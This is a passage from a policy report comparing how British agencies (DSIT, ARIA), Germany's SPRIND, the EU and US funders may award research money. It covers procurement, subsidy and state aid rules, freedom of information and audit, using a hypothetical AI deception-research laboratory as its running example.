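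- Propriety: does it meet Parliament's standards of conduct, for example on conflicts of interest?
- Value for money: is it better than the alternatives, including doing nothing?
- Feasibility: can the body carry it out as planned and on time?

If a minister wants to proceed with something that fails a test, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction, and the minister takes responsibility.

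A department also needs the Treasury's consent for spending above its delegated limits, and for any spending, however small, that is novel, contentious or repercussive (likely to create pressure for similar spending elsewhere). HM Treasury's *Novel, contentious or repercussive spending* explains that the Treasury cannot delegate approval of such spending, and that the accounting officer is responsible for identifying proposals that need it. Under HM Treasury's *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026), the delegated limits will rise for most departments.

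The official's main obstacle would be the government's grants standard, GovS 015, which makes competition the default. A department can make a direct award, meaning one to a chosen recipient without competition, but it must approve the exception and set out the evidence for it in a business case. The laboratory's excellence would be weak evidence if three others could do the same work, but sole access to the model would be stronger.

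The official could instead refer the laboratory to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. A 2017 act requires the Secretary of State to have regard to the Haldane principle when funding or directing UKRI. The principle holds that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an expert assessment such as peer review, so a minister is not supposed to use UKRI to fund a favourite laboratory.

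If DSIT wanted to buy the research, it would need a contract. Section 11 of the *Procurement Act 2023* allows four ways of awarding a public contract: a competition, a direct award in special cases, a direct award after a competition has failed, and an award under an existing framework of suppliers. The Act applies to most central government service contracts above about £135,000, but it exempts research and development services meant to benefit the public, provided the contract does not also supply goods or works. The earlier rules also excluded most research and development contracts, according to isurv's *What is regulated procurement?* The deception study could qualify for the exemption if the laboratory published its results. A detector built for DSIT's own use probably would not, although the Act separately allows direct awards for some prototypes.

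The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits public support that gives an enterprise an economic advantage. A university doing independent research for publication does not usually count as an enterprise, but a start-up selling AI testing tools would. Before subsidising the start-up, the funder must be satisfied that the award is consistent with seven principles. The principles require, among other things, that the subsidy serve a public purpose, be no larger than necessary and change what the firm would otherwise do. Small awards can avoid this assessment, because an enterprise may receive up to £315,000 of "minimal financial assistance" over three financial years. The start-up could receive £300,000 this way if it had received no more than £15,000 of such assistance already. A competitor can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review a subsidy, and the tribunal can order the funder to recover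 the money.

Finally, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for recorded information. The body normally has 20 working days to reply, and it can refuse on certain grounds, such as commercial harm or excessive cost. If DSIT made a direct award to one laboratory, another could use the Act to ask for the business case.

### What Parliament and the Treasury gave ARIA

The UK government promised a new funder of high-risk research in December 2019 and later set aside £800 million for it. Its 2021 policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, presented the agency as a complement to UKRI. In February 2022 Parliament passed the act creating ARIA, which came into legal existence in January 2023.

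Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ARIA do research, commission it or support others to do it. It can give this support through grants, loans, investments, prizes or any other means. ARIA could therefore give the deception laboratory a grant, offer a prize to the first team that finds the false answers planted in a model, and buy shares in a company that turns the winning method into a product. It may fund work abroad, but must have regard to the desirability of benefiting the United Kingdom. Economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life would each count as a benefit, so few serious research projects would fail this test.

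Under section 3 of the Act, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the potential benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. This helps ARIA's accounting officer defend a failed project as reasonable value for money, since Parliament foresaw that many would fail. But the section does not oblige ARIA to take risks, so the agency's chair, Matt Clifford, overstates it when he writes in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act "mandates" a high risk appetite.

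Parliament excluded ARIA from the procurement regulations then in force, and the Procurement Act 2023 preserves that exclusion. Section 2 lists ARIA as an "excluded authority" alongside the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It also excludes bodies under public control only because ARIA controls them, so ARIA could set up a subsidiary without bringing it under the procurement rules.

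For a pure research contract, this exclusion adds little to the research exemption that every British public body can use. It matters more when a project mixes research with other purchases. If the deception laboratory also needed £2 million of specialised computing equipment, DSIT might have to hold a competition for it, whereas ARIA could buy it directly from a supplier. ARIA also does not have to argue about whether a prototype counts as research.

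The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies mainly to bodies on a list, and ARIA is exempt because Parliament did not add it. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) show that other laws use the same list to define public authorities, so Parliament had to amend several of them, including laws on data protection and income tax, to treat ARIA as if it were on the list.

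Some of ARIA's freedoms come from agreements with the government rather than from the Act. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the Treasury approved, promises the agency "maximum autonomy over its research and project choice". ARIA needed only one business case for the whole multi-year settlement announced in 2020, so it did not have to seek DSIT or Treasury approval for each programme. The agreement ties that concession to the 2020 settlement, and the government could attach different terms to later funding.

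The Chancellor also let ARIA pay 24 senior people above the Treasury's usual approval thresholds for ten years. Four are executives, and the other 20 hold posts such as programme manager, scientist and head of unit. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who previously ran an office at DARPA, earns between £380,000 and £385,000 a year before bonuses. Licklider's ARPA had no such exemption, but it could recruit people on leave from universities and companies for a year or two.

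### What still applies

ARIA gets its money from DSIT as *grant in aid*, an annual payment that Parliament approves as part of the department's budget. The Act allows DSIT to attach conditions to the money. Under the framework agreement, ARIA must follow *Managing Public Money*, and its chief executive is its accounting officer. If the board told her to do something she thought incompatible with her duty as accounting officer, she would have to refuse and tell the department.

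ARIA must also stay within the spending limits in a delegation letter from DSIT, and seek approval for novel, contentious or repercussive spending. Because ARIA exists to fund novel research, the framework agreement separates the research from the financial arrangement: DSIT accepts that investing in novel or contentious research should not count as novel or contentious spending. ARIA can therefore fund an unorthodox theory of AI deception without asking the Treasury, but would probably have to ask before guaranteeing the debts of start-ups in the field.

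The agreement names three government standards, on security, fraud and grants. Its main text tells ARIA to "have regard to" them as appropriate, which would let it award grants without competition for a good reason. But an annex says that ARIA "shall comply" with guidance that includes all three, unless someone has approved an adaptation. In its accounts, ARIA uses the looser wording for the grants standard and claims full adherence only to the fraud standard.

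Subsidy law applies to ARIA in full. The ARIA Act did not amend it, and the Subsidy Control Act, passed two months later, does not exempt the agency. When ARIA supports a company, it must therefore assess the award much as DSIT would, and a rival could challenge the award before the tribunal. An applicant who lost an ARIA competition for a university grant could not use that route, but could ask a court for judicial review, which tests whether the decision was lawful and rational, not whether it was right. The applicant could also complain through a member of Parliament to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration.

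The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits ARIA's accounts each year and may examine whether the agency gets value for money. ARIA must include a right of access to documents in its grants and contracts, so that the auditor can check how recipients spend the money.

ARIA also imposes its own conditions. The 39-page standard grant agreement that ARIA (2024) published provides for a quarterly review of each grant and requires at least £5 million of employers' liability insurance. ARIA's (2025) cost rules allow no profit on a grant and at most 10 per cent on a research contract. Most of these conditions would be familiar to the laboratory from its other funders. The quarterly review is more demanding than the annual report an American university must submit under the Uniform Guidance, and it gives ARIA four chances a year to reconsider the project.

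| | A research award by DSIT | A research award by ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials, within limits set by the Treasury | ARIA's executives approve the programme, and a programme director runs it |
| Competition for a grant | The default under the grants standard, with approved exceptions | ARIA must at least have regard to the same standard |
| Competition for a contract | Required above a threshold, unless an exemption or direct award ground applies | Procurement law does not require it |
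| Treasury consent | Needed for novel or contentious spending | Needed for unusual financial arrangements, but not for unusual research |
| Subsidy law | Applies | Applies |
| Freedom of information | Applies | Does not apply, except for environmental information under separate regulations |

### ARIA's spending in 2025–26

ARIA's third annual report is the best evidence so far of how an agency with these freedoms operates. In the year to March 2026, ARIA signed new agreements worth £221 million, down from £295 million the year before. Its spending rose from £30.7 million to £152.3 million as earlier programmes got under way. It ended the year with 86 staff and 15 programmes.

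Parliament had authorised £183.9 million, so ARIA left about £32 million unspent. ARIA says the underspend was deliberate, because it adjusts funding during the year as evidence comes in and does not try to spend up to its limit. That is a sensible policy for a funder that stops weak projects, but delays in starting good ones would produce the same underspend. Under the framework agreement, ARIA loses any grant in aid it has not drawn by the end of the year, so a programme director who cancels a project in March cannot save the undrawn money for April.

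Universities received 38.3 per cent of the year's research awards by value, non-profit organisations 28.5 per cent and companies 21.4 per cent. Most of the rest went to public sector bodies. The auditor gave a clean opinion, which covered whether ARIA had spent the money for the purposes Parliament intended.

Two of the top three strategic risks in the report are also new. One concerns how ARIA selects and challenges programmes, and the other is that it might manage its portfolio too passively. In response, ARIA recruited a chief technology officer, revised the minimum standards a programme must meet before executives approve it, and introduced annual programme reviews. Programme directors are therefore constrained more by ARIA's managers than by government.

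### Safeguarded AI

The ARIA programme most relevant to AI safety is Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known online as davidad, designed it after joining ARIA in 2023 in its first group of programme directors. It falls within a broader field he chose, which ARIA called Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA published his argument for the programme and invited comments before committing the money. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, became the programme's scientific director in 2024.

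Dalrymple wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees. If an AI were used to balance an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below a certain level. The AI would then propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that the proposal meets the requirement if the model is accurate. A much simpler program would check the proof, so the operators would not have to trust the AI.

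Sceptics doubt that anyone can model complicated systems well enough for such a proof to mean much. A proof about a grid is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and nobody has a comparable model of a human body or a society. The programme's supporters reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, that a guarantee can allow for uncertainty, and that useful work can start with well-understood systems. A peer review panel might have disagreed and funded a less risky project. ARIA's procedure let a single director commit £59 million to the programme once the agency's leaders had agreed.

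Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. ARIA invited proposals for these parts in separate calls. A list of forthcoming awards (ARIA, 2025) includes a £1 million competition in the machine learning part for 3.5 months of work, starting in June 2025, which ARIA would fund by grant, contract or both. ARIA could lawfully have awarded the money without a competition. It also left the type of agreement open until it knew who had won, which would be harder for an American agency bound by the 1977 Act's purpose test.

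ARIA therefore gives its directors most of their freedom at the start, when they choose the problem. By the time a laboratory applies, the process looks fairly ordinary, with a published call, a deadline and a selection. Licklider started with the people rather than the problem.

The deception laboratory might have found the programme a poor fit, because the laboratory's detectors would produce evidence about a model, not a proof. ARIA also offers smaller "seed" awards for ideas outside a main programme, and ARIA (2024) lists a ceiling of £500,000 for each climate seed. A similar award could cover the whole deception study if a programme director working on AI invited such ideas.

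During 2025–26, ARIA pivoted parts of Safeguarded AI "to strengthen the technical foundations and tooling needed for future approaches", according to its annual report. This suggests a shift towards the mathematical tools. Clifford links ARIA's revisions in AI to the speed of progress in the field, which is plausible because a plan written in early 2024 assumed much weaker AI systems than those available two years later. But the explanation is short for a programme of this size, and the report does not include how much money moved or which teams lost out. If DSIT had run the programme, a researcher could have requested the internal papers under the Freedom of Information Act, from which ARIA is exempt.

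### The argument over freedom of information

Ministers defended the exemption in Parliament in 2021 mainly by arguing that ARIA would have a small staff, which should not spend its time answering freedom of information requests. They added that ARIA would publish accounts, and that universities and government departments would still have to answer requests about their own dealings with it. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the prime minister who had campaigned for the agency, told MPs that it needed extreme freedom from the civil service's normal rules.

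Opponents of the exemption included Labour, the Scottish National Party and the Campaign for Freedom of Information. They pointed out that DARPA, ARIA's model, answers requests under America's freedom of information law and receives only a few dozen a year. Britain's Freedom of Information Act already protects commercial secrets and unfinished research, and it lets a body refuse requests that would cost too much. Criticism of the government for awarding pandemic contracts to firms with political connections also made the exemption harder to defend. Attempts to bring ARIA under the Act failed.

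The practical argument for exempting ARIA from freedom of information requests was stronger in 2021 than it is now. If ARIA received 300 requests a year, far more than its critics expected, and each took ten hours, answering them would take 3,000 hours, or the work of about two full-time employees. That would be a heavy burden for an agency with five staff, but one with 86 could manage it.

A better argument for the exemption is that it encourages candour. A programme director who knows that a newspaper may print her emails might avoid writing that a famous professor's proposal is poor, or might choose the professor to avoid a row. Freedom of information law has an exemption for frank advice, but officials cannot be sure in advance that it will apply. But ARIA is also exempt from procurement law, so two of the usual ways of discovering favouritism are missing. A losing bidder cannot use a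 procurement claim to see how ARIA chose the winner, and a journalist cannot use a freedom of information request to get the scores.

The framework agreement partly makes up for this exemption by requiring ARIA to publish who receives its programme funding (except where national security prevents it), how the money is distributed by region, and data on its running costs. The public can find out who got an award, but has no right to learn who else applied or why they were rejected. People can still request information from the other party to an agreement with ARIA. DSIT may release information it holds about ARIA, and British universities are covered by the Act, although both can refuse on the usual grounds. Public records law also applies to ARIA, so historians should eventually see many of its papers.

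Environmental information is the main exception. ARIA must comply with the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which give the public a right to information on matters such as emissions and activities likely to affect air, water or land. The regulations cover little AI research, except perhaps a data centre's electricity use, but they matter a great deal for ARIA's most controversial programme.

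### Criticism of ARIA's choices

That programme, Exploring Climate Cooling, studies ways to reduce global temperatures artificially, such as thickening Arctic sea ice or making clouds reflect more sunlight. In 2024, ARIA expected to spend £30 million to £50 million on 10 to 20 projects. A year later it announced 21 projects, including some small outdoor experiments, with a budget of about £57 million.

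Climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert of Oxford and Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania attacked the programme in the *Guardian* in 2025. They argued that cooling technologies treat a symptom of climate change, carry serious risks and weaken the pressure to cut emissions. ARIA replied that the world may one day consider using these methods in an emergency, and that it would be better to know beforehand whether they work. It promised to keep the outdoor experiments small, consult local people, publish environmental assessments and submit the programme to an independent oversight committee.

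Both sides have a reasonable case on the science, but it matters more for discretion that ARIA needed neither a consensus among climate scientists nor a minister's approval before it started. That freedom allows an agency to fund unpopular approaches to AI safety as well as research that many experts think harmful. The government's one visible response to climate concerns was mild. According to DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), the department added a sentence in April 2023 asking ARIA to have regard to how its projects contribute to climate targets, without prejudice to its freedoms.

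Other critics object to British public money going abroad, especially to American technology and venture capital firms. Foreign recipients received 14.6 per cent of ARIA's awards by value in 2025–26. Several of the "Activation Partners" that ARIA pays to help researchers start companies, including Pillar VC and Fifty Years, have American roots. ARIA replies that it chooses these partners through an open competition, that all the contracted work takes place in Britain, and that it does not invest in the partners' funds. These conditions answer the charge that ARIA directly subsidises foreign investors, but they do not prevent a company that begins in Britain from later moving to California, as some British start-ups do without ARIA's help.

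### Could a minister stop a programme?

Unlike American research grants, ARIA's awards need no check by a political appointee, and the Act gives ministers no general power to direct the agency. The Secretary of State can give ARIA orders only if he or she considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". The explanatory notes suggest that a minister might use this power to end a particular partnership. The power could cover an AI safety project that shared dangerous model capabilities with a foreign laboratory, but it should not be available just because a project is unfashionable.

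A minister can also influence ARIA less directly, through its board. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and all the other non-executive members except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who sits on the board automatically. The Secretary of State can remove these appointees on any grounds he or she considers appropriate, and non-executives must form a majority of the board. The chair appoints the executives, and the Secretary of State can block or remove one only for reasons of national security. A minister could therefore replace the people who oversee the chief executive, but would find it hard to remove the chief executive.

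ARIA is less protected against conditions on its funding. Section 4 of the Act lets the Secretary of State attach conditions to the money and does not restrict what they may cover. A future minister might try to bar ARIA from spending any of it on long-term AI safety. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* commits the four governments of the United Kingdom not to steer ARIA's funding in this way, but it describes itself as a statement of political intent that no court can enforce. ARIA could still argue that a minister may not use a funding power to defeat the purpose of the Act that granted it. British courts have accepted such arguments since the 1960s, though an agency that depends on the minister for next year's budget might hesitate to make one.

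The Act protects ARIA's existence better than its budget. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. After that, they must first consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. ARIA's first full review is also due in 2032. Parliament could pass a new act to abolish the agency sooner, or the government could cut its grant. A sudden cut would be awkward because ARIA had active research agreements worth £514.1 million in March 2026, and the laboratories that signed them would expect to be paid.

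## How much freedom do Germany and the European Union allow?

Britain could exempt ARIA from procurement law by changing its own rules because it had left the EU. Germany could not do the same for its equivalent, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND), because EU law takes precedence over German statutes. EU law limits a member state's freedom to choose its own researchers mainly through state aid law, which controls public support for enterprises, and procurement law, which controls public purchases.

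### When a research award counts as state aid

With some exceptions, Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits state support that favours particular enterprises, threatens to distort competition and affects trade between member states. An enterprise is any body that offers goods or services on a market, so a university can count as one when it sells its expertise.

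Suppose a German ministry wants to give a Munich university €300,000 for a version of the deception study. The European Commission's 2022 framework for research aid treats independent research as non-economic if it aims to increase knowledge and the university shares the results widely. The award would then not normally count as state aid, so state aid law would not stop the ministry from choosing the university without a competition. The university would have to account separately for any commercial work.

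An award to a start-up that sells AI testing tools would usually be aid. The government would have to notify the Commission and wait for approval before paying, unless it could use one of three main ways round this:

- A member state may give an enterprise up to €300,000 over three years as *de minimis* aid, which the EU regards as too small to matter. This would just cover the study if the start-up had received no other such aid.
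- The General Block Exemption Regulation allows larger awards without notification but caps the public share of the costs. The basic cap is 100 per cent for fundamental research, 50 per cent for industrial research and 25 per cent for experimental development.
- An investment on terms that a private investor would accept is not aid at all.

The caps are higher for small firms and for projects whose results are widely shared. If the start-up's study counted as industrial research and cost €500,000, the state could pay €350,000, or €400,000 if the firm published the results widely. The block exemption runs until the end of 2026, and the Commission has been preparing a replacement.

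None of these routes requires an open call. State aid law mostly limits how much a government may pay a firm, and the government is fairly free to choose which firm. But under the block exemption, the firm must apply in writing before it starts work, so a start-up that begins early could make its project ineligible.

If a government pays unlawful aid, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest, generally for up to ten years. A competitor can also challenge the aid in a national court. The company has to repay even if the ministry made the mistake, so a careful start-up will want to see the legal analysis before it spends the grant. In Britain, the rules that replaced this system let the funder assess most subsidies itself.

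### Buying research without a tender

The EU's 2014 procurement directive generally requires a central government body to hold a competition for service contracts worth €140,000 or more. The directive covers research services only if the buyer both pays the whole cost and keeps the benefits exclusively for its own use. A ministry could therefore pay the full price of the deception study and choose the laboratory without a competition, as long as others could use the results. It would normally need to hold one for a detector it meant to keep to itself.

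State aid law brings back some of the competition. A ministry that overpays a company for research is subsidising it, and an open competition is the easiest way to prove that the price was fair. Buyers often hold one through *pre-commercial procurement*, in which they hire several companies to work on the same problem, drop the weaker ones after each stage and let the companies keep most of the rights to the results.

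SPRIND uses this method for its innovation competitions, called challenges. *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament, sets out the terms. Participants own the intellectual property, but SPRIND can demand a free, permanent and non-exclusive right to use it. If a team fails to commercialise its results, SPRIND gains further rights. The challenge on detecting and preventing deepfakes, which is fairly close in subject to the deception study, accounts for 0.78 per cent of all the funding SPRIND has committed.

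### What slowed SPRIND

A German ministry usually funds research by publishing a funding guideline and hiring a project management agency to handle the applications. In 2018 the federal cabinet decided to create a separate agency for ideas that might transform a market or solve a major problem. The cabinet promised rules tailored to the agency's purpose, according to an expert statement in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut* (2023), a collection of papers for a parliamentary hearing. The agency, SPRIND, opened in Leipzig in December 2019 as a limited company wholly owned by the federal government.

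Inventors could approach SPRIND without waiting for a call for proposals. SPRIND could then give them a *validation contract*, a research contract to test whether the idea was promising. By September 2024 it had received more than 2,100 ideas and awarded about 90 of these contracts. Its innovation managers, who do much of what an American programme manager does, discuss each proposed contract with one another and with the directors, so no official decides alone.

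Once an idea passed the test, SPRIND could not simply give the inventor's company a large grant or buy shares in it. It had to set up a wholly owned subsidiary, which the federal government financed with loans. The subsidiary then signed a cooperation agreement with the inventor's company and owned any intellectual property the work produced.

An evaluation completed in December 2024 by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI, the consultancy Technopolis and the law firm Schalast found this arrangement largely unsuitable. Inventors had limited influence over the subsidiaries, the contracts were complicated and expensive, and some inventors withdrew. The subsidiaries also did research without selling anything, which made it harder to bring a technology to market or attract a buyer. The evaluators still wanted SPRIND to keep the option for a few projects, such as those needing complex technical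 infrastructure.

The evaluation, which the German government published with its answer, lists three other obstacles. SPRIND had to coordinate with several ministries, it planned its finances year by year, and a federal rule stopped it from paying staff more than comparable government employees. SPRIND already had considerable freedom to choose people but lacked a simple legal way to pay them.

### What the 2023 Act changed

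In a position paper, SPRIND's supervisory board traces the remedy to 2021, when work began on more flexible project financing. Parliament passed the resulting SPRIND Freedom Act on 17 November 2023, and the upper house, which represents the states, approved it on 15 December, according to the Bundesrat's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023). It took effect on 30 December. The table compares the earlier arrangements with the Act's text in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023).

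| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of support | Mainly validation contracts, challenges and subsidiaries | Also grants, loans and shares in existing companies |
| Shares in companies | Wholly owned subsidiaries | Up to 25 per cent of another company without federal consent |
| Money across years | Yearly instalments | The budget may let SPRIND manage up to 30 per cent of its innovation funds beyond the year's end |
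| Pay | No better than comparable federal staff | Exceptions for compelling reasons |
| Ministry supervision | Extensive coordination with the federal government as owner | Legal supervision, plus limited supervision of how SPRIND does its work |

The most important change was to give SPRIND public authority, so that it can award grants in its own name. With that authority, SPRIND must treat applicants as a government office would. Nobody has a right to a grant, but a rejected applicant could ask an administrative court to review whether SPRIND had treated applicants equally.

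The Finance Ministry must consent to any SPRIND stake above 25 per cent. If it does not object within four weeks of a complete application, the law treats it as having agreed. If it objects, it has up to three months from the application to decide. Experts told parliament that three months was too long for a start-up looking for investors, but by June 2026 SPRIND had never needed this consent. Start-ups rarely sell more than a quarter of their shares to one investor in a single round.

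The pay exception also covers staff at companies that SPRIND supports with grants or loans, for the first five years of support. The Bundesrat (2023) had asked for wording that clearly let SPRIND make these decisions instead of the Finance Ministry. Without the exception, a start-up that accepted a grant might have had to pay its AI researchers on a civil service scale.

SPRIND told the Deutscher Bundestag before the vote that it urgently needed to be able to use money across years. The Act permits this only up to the 30 per cent limit, with the amount set in the budget. Under the Act, half the proceeds from selling shares or intellectual property should also return to SPRIND's innovation funds. SPRIND has not yet had any such proceeds. Its only outside income by June 2026 was about €250,000 from a competition run by the University of Chicago.

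SPRIND has used the new powers on a modest scale. At the end of 2025 it reported €13 million in shares, €20.2 million in convertible loans (which can turn into shares) and €4.3 million in grants. A year earlier the figures were €5 million, €12.5 million and €200,000.

The Act could not exempt any of this from EU law. SPRIND's agreement with the government requires a written state aid opinion on every award and a comparison with market terms. When SPRIND buys shares, it always invests alongside others and usually gets the same rights as the leading private investor, which helps show that the investment is not aid. This works for a company such as Marvel Fusion, a Munich energy start-up in which SPRIND invested €5 million in 2024. A laboratory studying deception in AI would need a grant or a research contract instead if no private investor expected to profit from the results. It would also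 have to persuade SPRIND that its work might transform a market or solve a major technological or social problem.

*Administrative Fesseln der Innovationsförderung abstreifen* (2023), a paper by Germany's network of project management agencies (Netzwerk der Projektträger), argued that the same obstacles hold back the whole innovation system and that reform should extend beyond SPRIND. The agencies would benefit from wider reform, but their argument is reasonable because most German researchers will never deal with SPRIND. In 2025 the new governing coalition promised an "innovation freedom act" to free research from detailed funding rules.

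### How closely the ministry should watch

In German administrative law, *legal supervision* covers whether an agency obeyed the law, while *expert supervision* (*Fachaufsicht*) also covers whether it acted sensibly. The 2023 Act gives the research ministry both kinds of supervision over SPRIND. Under the Act, expert supervision should concentrate on whether SPRIND has suitable procedures and spends economically. The ministry does not approve individual awards in advance, but it can demand a report on any of them.

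Parliament was unsure whether SPRIND needed expert supervision and ordered a separate evaluation. Technopolis and Fraunhofer ISI finished it in November 2025, after interviewing 19 people, watching a supervisory board meeting and comparing SPRIND with ARIA and the Swiss and Swedish innovation agencies. They recommended abolishing expert supervision because they could find no useful control it provided that the government did not already have by other means.

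The German government has several ways to control its innovation agency, SPRIND. The agency's supervisory board must approve support above €10 million for any one company's project, and competitions that cost more than €5 million and last more than a year. Three ministries and two members of parliament hold five of the board's ten seats. SPRIND's evaluators regarded this as an effective veto, though it works only if all five vote together. As sole owner, the government can also instruct SPRIND's directors and overrule the board. As of June 2026 it had never overruled the board, but the evaluators thought that SPRIND anticipated the government's wishes and adjusted its behaviour to suit them.

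The legal chapter of the 2024 evaluation had instead called limited expert supervision a useful compromise, because unpaid board members may lack the time and staff to check whether SPRIND spends public money economically. The later evaluation found that board members were well informed and asked detailed questions, which partly answers this concern, but that some were struggling with the growing volume of papers. The best reason to abolish expert supervision is that the Act's wording is vague enough for a future official to insist on discussing every award beforehand.

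In June 2026 the German federal government said that the ministry and SPRIND were drafting "principles of cooperation", but it did not commit to abolition. These principles could discourage officials from interfering, but a later minister could change them more easily than a statute.

### The EU's own research money

When the Commission manages grants directly, it must follow the Financial Regulation, the general law on the EU budget, which was last recast in 2024. Under this regulation, the Commission normally awards grants after a published call for proposals. State aid law does not restrict these grants, because the money is not under a member state's control.

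The exceptions are narrow. The Commission may award a grant without a call in an emergency, to a body with a monopoly, or to a body named in the relevant legislation. It may also do so if the work needs a particular body's technical competence or specialisation and no call covers the work. For research, it can name a recipient in a programme's published work plan if the programme's founding law expressly allows this and no call covers the project. As in Britain, the deception laboratory would have a stronger case if it alone had access to an important model.

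In Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, outside experts normally judge proposals. A rejected applicant can ask the Commission to review the procedure, but not the experts' scientific judgement, and can also sue in the EU's General Court. When the EU's AI Office wants to buy safety work, it can publish a tender instead.

The European Innovation Council (EIC), which has about €10 billion for the same seven years, comes closest to ARPA. It employs programme managers on temporary contracts, many of them scientists or entrepreneurs. They propose themes for competitions, bring funded teams together and advise on whether projects should change direction or stop. In some themed competitions they also help to choose a set of projects that complement one another, so a proposal can win ahead of one with a higher score. But the projects must come from proposals that answered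 a call and satisfied the evaluators, so a programme manager who finds a promising researcher outside a competition can only suggest that she apply.

### Proposals for a European ARPA

In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended turning the European Innovation Council's programme for early research into a genuine ARPA-type agency. He noted that government officials, rather than leading scientists, mostly ran the programme, and that it had €256 million for 2024, compared with DARPA's $4.1 billion.

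The European Commission's July 2025 proposal for the next Horizon Europe programme, covering 2028 to 2034, would provide €175 billion, including about €39 billion for a section that contains the European Innovation Council (EIC). It would also expand the EIC's use of ARPA methods. The EIC's 2026 work programme already includes a pilot in which teams receive a small first grant and compete for a larger one. Existing law allows the pilot, but the 2028 programme needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Its budget also depends on a separate seven-year spending plan that every member state must accept.

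The Financial Regulation requires the EIC to publish calls, and more money and more programme managers would not remove that duty. The EU's legislators could write a broader exception for the EIC, but they would have to persuade national governments, which have good reason to like open calls. All 27 member states pay into the budget, and with an open call each knows that its researchers can at least compete. A programme manager who funded laboratories through personal contacts would probably favour the few cities where those contacts work, as Licklider favoured Cambridge, Massachusetts.

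## Who checks the money afterwards, and does checking make funders cautious?

Once the deception team has its award, officials who did not choose the project can ask where the money went. They mostly cannot judge the science, but some of them can make the university repay the money. People who want bolder research funding often claim that fear of these officials, more than the law, makes funders choose safe projects.

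### Checks on an American grant

A university that spends at least $1 million of federal awards in a year must have an independent audit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Audit requirements* (2026). The Single Audit Act of 1984 introduced this *single audit* to replace separate audits of each grant. The auditor examines the university's accounts and tests whether it followed the rules of its main federal programmes. Federal research awards normally count together as one programme, so the auditor might check the deception project's payroll or might not examine the project at all. The auditor's report goes into a public database, and the funding agency then has six months to decide whether the university must repay any spending that the auditor questioned.

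A small AI safety non-profit whose only federal money was a $300,000 grant would be exempt from the federal single audit, though it would have to keep its records and show them to the agency on request. OMB raised the threshold for single audits from $750,000 in its 2024 revision. Its blocked 2026 proposal would not change the threshold, according to Pease Bell's *OMB’s 2026 Single Audit and Uniform Guidance Overhaul* (2026).

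Each large agency also has an inspector general, who audits and investigates both the agency and the people it pays. The DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes the office's mission as promoting economy, efficiency and effectiveness in the Defense Department's programmes. An inspector general can read the agency's files and subpoena a university's documents, but cannot cancel a grant or discipline anyone. The inspector general usually makes recommendations to the agency or, if there may have been a crime, refers the case to the Justice Department. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them.

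The False Claims Act carries the heaviest financial penalties. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, and recklessness counts as knowledge. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of the proceeds. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used a technician's falsified data to win and keep federal research grants. A former colleague of the technician brought the case and received more than $33 million. If the deception team's university charged a student's salary to the wrong grant by mistake, it would normally just repay the money, but it could face a false claims case if it had ignored repeated warnings about such charges.

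Research security rules cover researchers' other sources of support. Under an act of January 2021, applicants must disclose their other research funding, foreign or domestic, and an agency can reject an application or end an award if they knowingly leave something out. The CHIPS and Science Act bars people in certain recruitment programmes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from working on federal research awards. In 2023 Stanford paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for 12 of its researchers. A member of the deception team with a visiting post in Beijing should list the post even if it is unpaid.

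The public can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, including successful proposals, though the agency can remove confidential business information first. The Act does not usually cover a private university's own files, but it does cover data behind published findings that an agency has used to make a legally binding rule. If a regulator relied on the team's paper to set a standard for AI products, a company that disliked the standard could request the data. Public universities must also answer records requests under state law.

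### Checks on a British award

On 5 June 2025 MPs on the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned Ottoline Leyser, then chief executive of UKRI, and Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, about *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a critical report the National Audit Office (NAO) had published three weeks earlier. This is the normal sequence in Britain. The NAO can demand documents and explanations from a public body, but it may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives. It reports to Parliament on whether the body got value for money, and the committee then asks the accounting officer to explain the findings in public.

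Neither the NAO nor the committee can cancel a grant or fine anyone. The government normally replies to the committee's recommendations within about two months and may reject them. The main sanction for a senior official is uncomfortable questioning by MPs and any press coverage that follows.

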